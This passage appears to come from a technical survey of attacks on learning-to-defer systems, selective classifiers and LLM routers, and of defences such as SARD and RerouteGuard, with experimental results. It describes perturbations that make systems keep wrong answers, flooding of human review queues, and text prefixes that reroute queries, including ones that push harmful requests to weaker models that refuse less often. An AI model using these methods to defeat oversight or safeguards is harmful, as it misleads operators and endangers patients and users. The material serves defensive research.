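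One of the selective classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested has an extra output for rejection, like the "defer" score in the clinic example. They attacked it with a standard set of attacks on ordinary classifiers, and also by raising the share of each wrong class in turn and keeping the most successful attempt. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, R(0) was 53.3%. The network rejected only about 2% of unaltered images, so for at least roughly 51% of images there was an input within the budget that it accepted and mislabelled. This figure includes the 12% or so of accepted images that it got wrong without any change. The total robust loss was 0.533 for every version of ℓ they tried, so the attacks aimed at causing rejections added practically nothing. With twice the budget, R(0) rose to 90.5%. This classifier had been trained to resist perturbations, so an extra output for declining is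 not a safeguard in itself.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

If the model already answers a case wrongly, an attacker can make the system keep the case by raising the model's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose the clinic's model calls a melanoma a mole with 60% confidence, and the system sends every image with confidence below 77.5% to the dermatologist. Raising the confidence to 77.5% is enough to make the system keep the image.

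Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that can make a system keep many cases and answer them wrongly. The attack takes one small step that lowers the classifier's confidence if its label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, the attacker halves its size and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a white-box attack with a maximum step of 0.005 left the EfficientNet-B0 classifier's accuracy at 77.67%, but almost all of the most confident fifth of its predictions became wrong.

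Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separately trained output, the selector, that decides which inputs to accept. A version that accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 0.67% on them. An attack on the selector raised this to 7.72%, and an attack on the confidence of the class scores raised it to 8.29%. The classifier was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so accepting every one of those would have given an error rate of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. The second attack therefore caused the system to accept nearly all of the classifier's existing mistakes. It did this without using the selector, presumably because the selector and the class scores share most of a network. One-stage deferral systems share a network in the same way.

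That ceiling of 8.30% is also the main limitation of these attacks. They can let through mistakes that deferral would have caught, but unlike attacks on the label, they can't create new ones. Saving the picture could also erase much of the smallest alterations, since the average white-box step on EfficientNet-B0 was 0.0026, less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The black-box attacks used larger steps, about seven levels on average for the largest budget, and were still effective. When only EfficientNet-B0's most confident predictions were accepted, their error rate, averaged over every possible cut-off, rose from 6.9% to 30.1%.

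In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended this to models that answer questions about images in words. They allowed changes of up to 8/255, saved each altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file, and discarded any that changed even one character of the model's answer. They tested four models on three sets of questions, with seven ways of estimating confidence, from the probabilities of the words in the answer to small classifiers applied to the model's internal state. For each combination, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. It was typically 72% to 83% before the attack and 9% or less afterwards. It fell below 50% in 83 of the 84 combinations.

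An attack can make a system that hands off low-confidence answers do worse than one that never hands off anything. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. For one model on one set of questions, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in that test were correct, so accepting every answer would have given 50%.

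Both attacks, as described so far, require the attacker to know which answers are right, and few outsiders would. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who uses the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. For the two confidence estimates on which they could test this fairly, correct answers then ranked above wrong ones in confidence 26% to 46% of the time, which is still worse than chance but much less extreme than when the attacker knows the right answers. This attack does more damage when the original confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it then guides the attacker better.

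Other kinds of model have similar weaknesses. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a small network built to estimate its own uncertainty, and found that small perturbations strongly shifted the estimates on handwritten digits. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) developed attacks on models that classify the nodes or links of a graph, changing the models' confidence but not their predicted labels. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied language models that state their confidence in words. It examined how far altered questions lowered that confidence when the answer stayed the same, and found that large drops were more common when the answer changed. Lower confidence would lead to needless deferrals, so this last result provides little evidence about attacks that make a system keep cases it answers wrongly.

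### What a confidence threshold can stop

A confidence threshold makes some attacks on the label harder. Suppose a two-class model scores "mole" 1.0 below "melanoma" on a clean image, and each brightness level in the attacker's budget can shift this gap by 0.5. Two levels make the scores equal, and anything more changes the label. To pass a threshold of 77.5%, "mole" has to lead by 1.24, which takes about 4.5 levels. An attacker with a budget of three levels can make the model mislabel the image, but the system will hand off the case. With eight levels, "mole" leads by 3.0 and the model's confidence in the wrong label is 95%.

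The threshold raises the budget that the attacker needs, but doesn't protect the system once the attacker has that budget. The attacker can raise the confidence further with the same method, because continuing the search that makes the wrong class win also increases that class's share. A threshold of 99% would raise the required budget to about 11 levels and stop this attack, but the system would then hand off every clean image on which the model was less than 99% confident.

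Chen and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers that had been trained on perturbed images. They set the thresholds to reject 1% of the unperturbed images that the classifier labelled correctly on MNIST, and 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Rejecting a perturbed image didn't count as a failure, so the attacker had to make the classifier confident in a wrong answer.

| Images and budget | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy with a threshold |
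|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 84.7% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The threshold produced a sizeable gain only on MNIST at the smaller budget, and that gain disappeared at the larger one. On CIFAR-10, the threshold slightly reduced accuracy at 16/255, probably because the measure counts rejecting an unaltered image as a failure, and this system rejected 13% of them.

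Taking the confidence estimate from a different model helps only while the attacker cannot access that model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used an independently trained model to check the answers, and it withstood changes computed on other models. It became less reliable once the attacker could query it, and an attacker with full access to its gradients defeated it as completely as the internal estimates. A separately trained rejector is probably vulnerable to the same attack, and the two-stage experiments gave the attacker full access to the rejector.

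## Attacks that flood human experts or the costliest model

An attacker can also make a system hand off cases it would have answered correctly itself. Those cases may still get the right answer, but the attack increases spending on experts, makes people wait longer, and can use up the time experts need for other people's cases.

### Who gains from needless deferrals

In their two-stage study, Montreuil and colleagues mention that an attacker might want to earn fees for an affiliated expert, overwhelm the agents, or drive up running costs. The first aim requires a targeted attack. For the other two, the attacker can let the system choose the expert, so any perturbation that lowers the predictor's score far enough will work.

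Research on language model routers, which choose between cheap and expensive models, adds a fourth motive. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) call it arbitrage in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. An application's operator charges a low price per query, expecting a cheap model to answer most queries. A customer who can force queries to the expensive model gets better answers than they paid for, and the operator covers the difference. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) also lists such customers among the risks of learned routers.

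An attacker may need to alter only one image to make the system keep a case it gets wrong instead of deferring it, but flooding takes many altered images. The attacker therefore needs either to submit many images or to control a channel that carries other people's submissions.

### How few cases it takes

Suppose the clinic's system receives 1,000 images a day and defers 100 of them to dermatologists, who can review 150. An attacker can exceed their capacity by making the system defer 51 of the other 900 images, or 5.7%. If only half the perturbations work, the attacker has to alter 102 images, or 11.3% of the 900.

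The attacker could also submit new images. At the usual deferral rate, the attacker would need 510 ordinary images to cause 51 more deferrals, but only 51 if each has a perturbation that works.

Demand can exceed capacity even when the average load is below it, because the number of deferrals varies from day to day. If the system defers ordinary images independently of one another, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 9.5. An attacker who adds 45 deferrals a day raises the average to 145, and demand then exceeds the capacity of 150 on more than a quarter of days.

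If the attacker alters a tenth of the images the system would have kept, or 90 a day, the dermatologists get 190 cases a day, 40 more than they can review. The consequences depend on the clinic's rule for the overflow.

| Overflow rule | Effect each day |
|---|---|
| Cases wait | The backlog grows by 40 |
| The clinic drops them | 40 patients get no answer, about 21 of them with unaltered images |
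| The model answers | The predictor labels 40 images, about 21 of which it would normally have deferred |

If cases wait, the backlog reaches 400 after ten days and a new case waits 2.7 days for a doctor. When the attack stops, the clinic needs eight days to catch up because it has only 50 spare places a day. Reviewing the most doubtful images first wouldn't help much, because the attack makes easy images look doubtful.

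The figure of 21 in the other two rows assumes that altered and unaltered images arrive in random order, so that 100 in every 190 overflow cases are genuine. An attacker can raise this figure to 40 by submitting the 90 altered images early each morning, because they then take 90 of the 150 places and all the overflow cases are genuine.

Letting the predictor answer gives every patient a result the same day, and it does no harm on altered images that the predictor would have labelled correctly anyway. But the system deferred the genuine images because the predictor is poor at them. If it is right on 60% of these, the clinic gets about 8 errors a day from the genuine images the predictor keeps, or 16 if the attacker's images arrive first. If 150 altered images arrive first, the doctors see none of the genuine cases and the number of errors rises to 40.

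All of these kept errors are on images the attacker did not alter. An attacker who cannot alter a particular photograph, or cannot perturb it enough to stop the system deferring it, could still prevent doctors from reviewing it by flooding the queue that day. A test that perturbs one image at a time and checks the answer would miss this attack. To detect it, the clinic would have to simulate a whole day's cases with a realistic limit on reviews.

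### Deferral rules that take the queue into account

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) replaced the fixed consultation cost with a queue. In its model of a social platform, software decides whether each new post stays up, and separately whether to send it for human review. The software's decision stands until a reviewer reverses it. A review is useful only while people are still viewing the post, so a long wait can have the same effect as no review. Reviewers are also scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

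Platforms commonly review posts whose estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that this overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive together and leaves them underused when few do. Their rule compares the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed over its lifetime with a penalty for delay, which they estimate from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Suppose the expected loss for one type is 0.2 per period over 50 periods, or 10 in total. If the rule weights the loss and the penalty equally, it sends a post of that type for review only while fewer than ten others are waiting.

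An attacker could exploit this by filling the queue with ten posts of that type, so that the next one gets no review. The flood would also affect other types, because reviewers take posts from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

Lykouris and Weng proved that their rule stays close to a benchmark even when arrivals and reviewer numbers change over time, so a sudden surge doesn't break the guarantee. But the benchmark faces the same surge with the same limited staff, so a flood makes both worse, and many harmful posts can stay up even while the rule stays close to the benchmark. The proof also relies on the software receiving each post's true type, which no longer holds if a perturbation makes a harmless post look like a borderline one.

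*To Defer or Not to Defer?* puts a language model in front of a queue of experts. The best policy there is to defer a query when

model's accuracy at this confidence level < 1 − M(b) / c_e

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M(b) is the cost of adding one more query to a queue of b, including the delay it causes later queries. M(b) is complicated in general. For the last query of the period, if the experts finish one query per round with probability μ, the paper's formulas give

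M(b) = c_exp + c_hold · ((b + 1)/μ − 1)

where c_exp is the cost of a review and c_hold is the cost of keeping one query waiting for one round. Take a wrong answer to cost 1, a review 0.1 and each round of waiting 0.01, with μ = 0.5. The threshold is then 89% when the queue is empty and 49% when 20 queries are waiting. A query that the model has a 60% chance of getting right goes to an expert on a quiet day and stays with the model on a busy one. An attacker can therefore cause kept errors well before the queue is full. Once it is full, the system can't defer at all and gives out the model's own answer, as under the clinic's third overflow rule.

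This is the right thing to do when queries are honest, and in the paper's tests on medical questions, a rule that ignored the queue did worse whenever the experts couldn't keep up. An attacker can still exploit it, and may also be able to exploit the way the system learns. The system estimates the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' reviews. Suppose the model is right on 40% of ordinary queries at some low confidence level. The attacker adds queries that the model answers correctly but with artificially low confidence, as the confidence attacks in the previous section produce. If the experts review 100 ordinary queries and 90 altered ones, the model appears to be right on (40 + 90)/190, or 68%. With a threshold of 60%, the system would stop deferring at that level and answer 60% of the ordinary queries there wrongly. It would also stop collecting the reviews that could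 correct the estimate, because it learns the right answer only for queries it defers.

The paper on smart model routing describes a similar danger for routers that retrain on the results of their own decisions. An attacker who keeps injecting queries and can see or influence where they go may be able to bias later versions of the router.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each expert can receive and look for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors. Such a limit would also cap what a dishonest expert could earn from diverted cases. But if easy cases use up that expert's limit, the cases they are best at go to someone else.

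None of these three studies models an attacker. Lykouris and Weng let the volume of posts vary but draw each post's harmfulness at random according to its type. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes that queries are independent and always come from the same distribution. Alves and colleagues rely on advance estimates of expert error, and altered inputs could make those estimates wrong.

### Making a network or router spend more

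The experimental evidence on needless deferral comes mostly from systems whose "expert" is more computation. An early example is the multi-exit network, an image classifier that can answer at several points along the way once its confidence is high enough, so that only difficult images go through all its layers. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2021), in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, perturbed images to keep the network's confidence too low at every early exit. This removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early and made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical setup with small connected devices. Training on perturbed images gave only limited protection.

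A language model router is a deferral rule in which all the agents are language models. The usual kind scores how much a query needs the stronger, more expensive model and sends it there if the score passes a threshold. Text can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, so Shafran and colleagues added a short string of meaningless text before each query. They used an automatic search to find a string that raised the router's score, and the same string worked on different queries. Asking the router to treat a query as complex did not work well.

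The attack targeted four published routers, each set to send about half of all queries to the strong model. The table shows the percentage of queries first routed to the weak model that the attack moved to the strong one when the attacker had full access to the router.

| How the router works | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the query with past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
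| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small text classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The string never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one, so the attacker could add it to every query without knowing where each would have gone. Strings computed on one router also worked on others, though less reliably. They moved between 16% and 82% of multiple-choice questions to the strong model, depending on the pair of routers.

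The customer in the arbitrage example would get better answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, scores on the maths questions rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. If accuracy were the only measure, this attack would appear to be an improvement.

### What it cost commercial services

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tested the strings on commercial routers without access to the routers' internals. Each test used the same 72 open-ended questions.

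| Service | Sent to the strong model before | Effect of the attack | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79% to 91% of the rest | From $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15% to 21% of the rest | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 strings moved all the rest | From $0.03 to $0.25 |

The OpenRouter cost after the attack covers only the nine strings that worked. The other 31 had no effect, and Shafran and colleagues could not explain the difference because OpenRouter doesn't document its method.

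Unify's costs rose by a factor of about 1.7 and OpenRouter's by more than 8. The difference arose largely because OpenRouter had rarely used its expensive model before the attack. If a share s of queries normally goes to the strong model and the weak one is free, sending everything to the strong model multiplies the bill by 1/s, so a successful attack can cost more when routing had been saving the operator more. This formula gives a factor of about 2 for Unify and 25 for OpenRouter, although OpenRouter's cheaper model was not free.

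For the clinic, which defers 10% of its images, the same formula gives a factor of 10. But its dermatologists can review only 150 images a day, so review costs can rise by at most half. Deferred images beyond that limit lead to delays, missing answers or model errors left uncorrected. An operator that buys computing power can keep buying more, at least for a while, but the clinic reaches its limit on the morning the attack begins.

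### Later tests, and the easier direction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same four routers in *RerouteGuard*, with GPT-4o as the strong model. An attacker who could see only the router's scores moved 86% to 99% of the weak model's maths questions to the strong model. An attacker with no access to the router, who had a language model write an introduction typical of complex questions, moved 41% to 90%. A real outsider would probably do worse, because the researchers used the four target routers to pick the example questions.

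They also tried to send difficult queries to the weak model, which is the equivalent of making a deferral system keep a case. Attackers who could see the scores succeeded on 95% of maths questions against one router but only 10% against another. On other questions, some of these attempts sent more queries to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues think this is because adding strange text makes any query look more complex. If so, flooding is the easier attack on text routers, while image perturbations have less of this bias towards the strong model because they replace pixel values without adding anything to the picture.

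Attacks that send requests to the weak model are harder, but they can still do serious harm. Against the most vulnerable router, the attack raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 43% to 73%, because the weak model refused fewer of them. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also examines backdoors, which an attacker plants during the router's training and later triggers with a chosen input.

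Operators may have trouble noticing a flood, because some routers overuse the strong model even without an attack. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), a router built on a fine-tuned language model sent 100% of simple maths questions and 92% of simple coding tasks to the strong model.

### Defences and their price

Routers are meant to save money, so a defence has to be cheap. One option is to use a small language model to score how unnatural each query is, and flag the strangest. Against one router, this caught 97% of Shafran and colleagues' altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then searched for strings that raised the router's score but were no stranger than normal text by the same measure. The filter caught none of the queries altered with the string they examined, though on average the attack moved only 70% of that router's maths questions to the costlier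 model, instead of 98%.

Asking a large language model to inspect or rewrite every query might remove odd text, but it would use up much of the saving from routing, and rewriting could make the answers worse. Combining several routers doesn't seem to help. When Zhang and colleagues let their four routers vote, the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, is a small detector trained on pairs of ordinary and altered queries. It compares each query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, and it stopped nearly every attack of the kinds the detector had trained on. Attackers who had full access and included the detector in their search still succeeded on 26% to 32% of queries. At a success rate of 30%, the clinic's attacker would need to alter 170 images a day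 instead of 51 to exceed capacity, which is harder but still possible.

The detector also blocked about 4% of genuinely complex queries, which most need the strong model. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting flagged queries or sending them to the weak model, which is reasonable if cost is the only concern. In the clinic, however, sending suspicious images to the predictor would give attackers a new way to cause kept errors. They could make a melanoma look like part of a flood, and the defence would keep it from reaching the dermatologist.

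Shafran and colleagues also propose watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, and adjusting the threshold for each of them. A clinic could do something similar by limiting how many review slots any one source of images can take. This targets the volume a flood depends on, without having to recognise individual altered inputs. However, the system needs time to learn what is normal for each user, and some honest users have unusually difficult cases. An attacker can also open many accounts and send only a few queries from each.

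### Doubt created by the system's owner

Sometimes a system's owner causes the needless deferrals. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes an institution that trains its model to report low confidence for people the institution would prefer not to serve. A lender could do this to applicants from one district, then decline to decide their cases and use the model's uncertainty as an excuse. Because the model stays accurate overall, an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the manipulation. In a deferral system, such a model would send those applicants to the slow queue for human review.

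Filters that detect altered inputs don't help here, because the inputs are unaltered. Rabanser and colleagues instead have an auditor use a reference dataset to check whether the model's accuracy is higher than its confidence. A cryptographic proof shows that the reported confidence comes from the model in use, without revealing the model.

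## Training a separate deferral rule to withstand attack

The defences for routers mostly try to recognise altered inputs. For two-stage systems, Montreuil and colleagues instead train the rejector so that a small alteration rarely changes which agent gets the case. Their method, SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral), leaves the predictor and the experts unchanged. It starts from a loss that measures the damage an attacker could do and replaces it in stages with one that a training algorithm can minimise.

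### A separate perturbation for each agent

SARD starts from the same form of the deferral loss as the untargeted attack. For each agent j that the rejector doesn't choose, the loss adds a penalty τ_j, which is the total cost of all agents except j, and it then subtracts a constant. The obvious way to account for an attack is to take the maximum of this loss over the ball B_p(x, γ). The study assumes that only the rejector reads the altered input, so the agents' costs don't change, and the maximum is the highest cost among the agents the attacker can make the rejector choose.

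Montreuil and colleagues consider this version inadequate, because it doesn't look for the most harmful input for each agent separately. They give every agent its own perturbation x′_j, which tries to make the rejector choose someone else:

adversarial deferral loss = Σ_j τ_j · 1[some x′_j in the ball does not go to agent j] − (J − 1) · Σ_j c_j

Using a separate perturbation for each agent makes the problem easier to handle, although it describes a real attacker poorly. A real attacker has to choose one version of the image, and a loss with a single shared perturbation already covers everything such an attacker can do. With separate perturbations, each agent's term measures whether the rejector chooses that agent everywhere in the ball, a standard problem in robust classification for which researchers already had surrogate losses. The separation can only overstate the damage, so a rejector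 with a low adversarial deferral loss also has a low deferral loss under any single perturbation.

### What this loss rewards

For a given case, the adversarial deferral loss depends only on which agent receives the case and whether an attacker can change that. If every input in the ball goes to the same agent, every penalty applies except that agent's, and subtracting J − 1 times the agents' total cost leaves that agent's own cost. If the allocation can change, then for every agent some input in the ball goes elsewhere, so every penalty applies. The penalties add up to J times the total cost, and the same subtraction leaves the sum of all the agents' costs, including those of agents to which the attacker cannot redirect the case.

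We return to the melanoma example, first with the dermatologist as the only expert. The predictor's cost is 1 and the dermatologist's is 0.125, so the penalties are 0.125 for not choosing the predictor and 1 for not choosing the dermatologist. With one expert there is nothing to subtract. A rejector that always chooses the dermatologist incurs a penalty of 0.125, and one whose choice an attacker can switch incurs both penalties, 0.125 + 1 = 1.125.

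We can now add the general practitioner, at a cost of 1.05, and an invented third expert, a medical student who charges nothing but gets the lesion wrong, at a cost of 1. The total cost is then 3.175. The penalties are 2.175 for the predictor, 2.125 for the general practitioner, 3.05 for the dermatologist and 2.175 for the student. They add up to 9.525, and the amount to subtract is 2 × 3.175 = 6.35.

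| Where the images in the ball go | Loss with one expert | Loss with three experts | Worst cost an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the dermatologist | 0.125 | 6.475 − 6.35 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All to the predictor | 1 | 7.35 − 6.35 = 1 | 1 |
| Some to each of these two | 1.125 | 9.525 − 6.35 = 3.175 | 1 |

The loss overstates the damage only slightly with one expert, but with three it is more than three times the actual damage, even though the attacker still can't reach the general practitioner or the student. Each additional expert who would be wrong adds about 1 to the loss without making the attack any worse.

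Since costs are never negative, a fixed allocation to any agent, however poor, scores at least as well as one that an attacker can change. A rejector that makes worse decisions can therefore have a lower loss. Suppose both doctors would recognise the melanoma, at costs of 0.05 and 0.125, and there is no student. If an attacker can switch the rejector from one doctor to the other, the patient still gets the right diagnosis, but the adversarial deferral loss is 1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 1.175. A rejector that gives the image to the predictor under every attack has a loss of 1, even though the predictor mislabels the image.

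The effect can be large over a whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, the error rates of the predictor (39.0%) and the three experts (46.1%, 54.9% and 94.2%) add up to an average total cost of 2.34. Suppose a rejector is right on 72.8% of images, as the undefended one is. If an attacker could change its choice on 6% of otherwise typical images, the rejector would have a higher adversarial deferral loss than a rule that never defers. Under the obvious version of the loss, which is at most 1 per image here, the attacker would have to change its choice on at least 16% of images. A rejector that minimised the adversarial deferral loss would therefore give up deferral in many places where it was worth the risk.

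### From a step to a slope

The adversarial deferral loss is still a step function, so it can't guide training. Montreuil and colleagues first replace each step with a ramp. Let the lead of agent j over agent i be j's score minus i's score. The ramp depends on a chosen margin ρ:

- ramp(lead) = 1 if the lead is zero or negative
- ramp(lead) = 1 − lead/ρ if the lead is between 0 and ρ
- ramp(lead) = 0 if the lead is ρ or more

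In the logarithmic form that the experiments use, the margin loss for agent j is then

margin loss = the largest value, for x′_j in the ball, of log(1 + Σ_i ramp(lead of j over i at x′_j))

where the sum runs over j's rivals. With the scores from the earlier example, 0.8 for the predictor, 0.3 for the general practitioner and 1.4 for the dermatologist, the dermatologist leads by 0.6 and 1.1. If ρ = 1, the ramps are 0.4 and 0, and the value on the clean image is log 1.4 = 0.34. The rejector has made the right choice but still pays something, because its lead over the predictor is thin. If an attack raises the predictor's score to 1.5, that lead becomes −0.1, its ramp rises to 1, and the value is log 2 = 0.69. A rejector can bring the margin loss to zero only by keeping a lead of at least ρ over every rival throughout the ball.

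This is the version for which Montreuil and colleagues prove consistency. It is awkward to minimise, however. The ramp is flat once an agent has fallen behind, which is when the rejector most needs correcting. It also isn't convex, so a training algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. SARD therefore uses a smooth loss that is meant to lie above the margin loss:

smooth loss for agent j = −log(share of agent j) + ν · (largest distance that j's leads can move within the ball)

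The shares come from the scores on the clean image, divided by ρ. The first term is the same as in ordinary two-stage training, so only the second provides the defence. It is the Euclidean length of the list of changes that the perturbation causes in the differences between j's score and each of the other scores. The number ν sets how heavily these changes are penalised.

To show that this is an upper bound, one first bounds how much a perturbation can add to the margin loss. The logarithm rises no faster than the sum inside it, and each ramp changes by at most 1/ρ times the change in its lead. The increase is therefore at most 1/ρ times the total of the J changes, which is never more than √J times their Euclidean length. As long as ν is at least √J/ρ, the movement penalty is at least as large as any increase an attacker can cause. The first term is at least as large as the rest of the margin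 loss, because the exponential curve behind the shares is never below the ramp.

The experiments used much smaller values of ν than the proof requires. For three experts and ρ = 1, the proof needs ν to be at least 1.73, but on CIFAR-100 it was 0.01. At that setting the bound can fail. For example, if a single expert leads by 3 on the clean image and trails by 1 after the attack, the margin loss is 0.69, but the smooth loss is only 0.09 (0.05 for the clean image plus 0.01 × 4 for the movement). Training would therefore penalize a successful attack only lightly.

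Montreuil and colleagues probably had a practical reason for using such a small ν. In the example with two experts, suppose that the largest movement an attacker can cause is to raise the predictor's score by 0.7. Weighted by the agents' penalties, the movement terms then come to 0.03 at ν = 0.01, compared with 4.69 for the rest of the loss. At √2, the smallest value the proof allows for two experts, they come to 4.79, which more than doubles the loss. With a weight that large, training might well flatten the scores until the rejector gave every case to the same agent. Montreuil and colleagues describe ρ and ν as settings to choose by cross-validation, balancing good allocation against robustness. At the small values they used, the method is best understood as ordinary training plus a small penalty for large movements in the scores.

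The movement penalty applies equally to perturbations that strengthen the right agent's lead and to those that weaken it. Halving all of a rejector's scores also halves the penalty without changing its decisions or making it harder to attack, although the first term discourages this by rewarding large leads. And because the weights τ_j grow with the other agents' costs, the penalty is heaviest on cases that every agent would get wrong, where it makes no difference who answers.

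### The algorithm and what it costs to run

SARD minimises the smooth losses over the training set, along with a penalty Ω for large network weights:

average over training cases of Σ_j τ_j · (smooth loss for agent j) + η · Ω

For each batch of cases, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect the answers of the predictor and the experts on the clean inputs and work out each agent's cost.
2. For each agent, run projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that moves that agent's leads the furthest.
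3. Add up the smooth losses with their weights τ_j, include the weight penalty, and adjust the rejector to reduce the total.

Montreuil and colleagues call the loss convex, which is true when the scores are the variables being optimised. But the rejectors in the experiments were neural networks, whose scores depend nonlinearly on their parameters, so training could still end at a poor solution.

Step 2 takes most of the time. On CIFAR-100, with four agents and 40 search steps, each update needed about 160 forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. The table gives the settings, all with ρ = 1. An epoch is one run through the training data.

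| | CIFAR-100 | House prices | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν in the experiments | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Smallest ν that the proof covers | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Agents × search steps | 4 × 40 = 160 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Epochs, undefended | 500 | 100 | 70 |
| Epochs, SARD | 1,500 | 400 | 70 |

If the code followed the published algorithm, training with SARD took about 480 times as much computation as training the undefended rejector on CIFAR-100, 160 times as much on house prices and 60 times as much on object detection. The rejectors were small enough that a single graphics processor could still train them. For a rejector built on a large language model, the same increase could make the method impractical. Once trained, the rejector needs no extra computation, because it still processes each case only once.

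### Results with and without the defence

The undefended rejectors for classification and house prices came from two earlier methods by Mao and colleagues. For object detection, the comparison was with the method in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for tasks that combine classifying with predicting numbers. The agents, budgets and attacks were the same as in the attack experiments.

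On CIFAR-100, where the predictor alone is right on 61.0% of images, accuracy was as follows.

| Condition | Undefended | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steered to the predictor | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steered to expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD nearly triples accuracy under the untargeted attack, and under targeted attacks its accuracy stays within five points of its own clean result. However, it lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points, about half of the 11.8 points that the experts had added to the predictor's accuracy.

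Despite the targeted results, an attacker may still have some control over where SARD sends cases. If an attack moves typical images to expert 1, who is right 53.9% of the time, then SARD's fall in accuracy from 67.0% to 62.4% corresponds to moving 35% of the images. The same estimate gives 37% for the predictor, 22% for expert 2 and 4% for expert 3. For the undefended rejector, it gives between 89% and 99%. These rough figures could well be too low, since the easiest images to move to an expert are probably ones the expert is good at. SARD seems to be very effective at keeping cases away from an expert who is almost always wrong, but a dishonest partner who was reasonably competent might still collect fees on a third of the images with little effect on accuracy.

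Under the untargeted attack, the defended system has an error rate of 50.2%, 11.2 points higher than the predictor alone. A rule that never defers has an error rate of 39.0% whatever an attacker does to the rejector's input. It also has a lower adversarial deferral loss, 0.39 against at least 0.50 for SARD's rejector, because that loss can't be lower than the error rate under an actual attack. Any ordinary network could learn to choose the predictor every time, so SARD's rejector is far from minimizing the loss on which the method is based, presumably because ν was so small. In this case that is partly an advantage, since a rejector closer to the minimum might not have deferred at all.

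The other two tasks went better.

| Condition | House prices, error: undefended | House prices, error: SARD | Object detection, precision: undefended | Object detection, precision: SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.17 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Untargeted attack | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| Steered to the predictor | 0.19 | 0.17 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Steered to expert 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 17.4 | 39.7 |
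| Steered to expert 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 20.4 | 39.5 |
| Steered to expert 3 | 0.41 | 0.18 | – | – |

On house prices, the defence does not measurably increase error on clean inputs, and it removes almost all the damage from attacks. The predictor alone has an error of 0.27, so even under attack the defended system keeps nearly all the benefit of its experts. This task suits a stable rejector because latitude alone largely determines which expert is best. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the rejector has to judge from a small photograph which of 100 categories it might show, and two images that look alike may need to go to different experts.

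In object detection, SARD keeps 4.4 of the 4.9 points of precision that deferral adds on clean images. Under every attack its precision is between 39.0 and 39.7, close to the predictor's own 39.5, possibly because nearly all the perturbed images go to the predictor even when the attacker is trying to send them to an expert. The predictor would be a sensible fallback, since it is by far the best single agent here. A different mix of agents could also happen to give the same precision.

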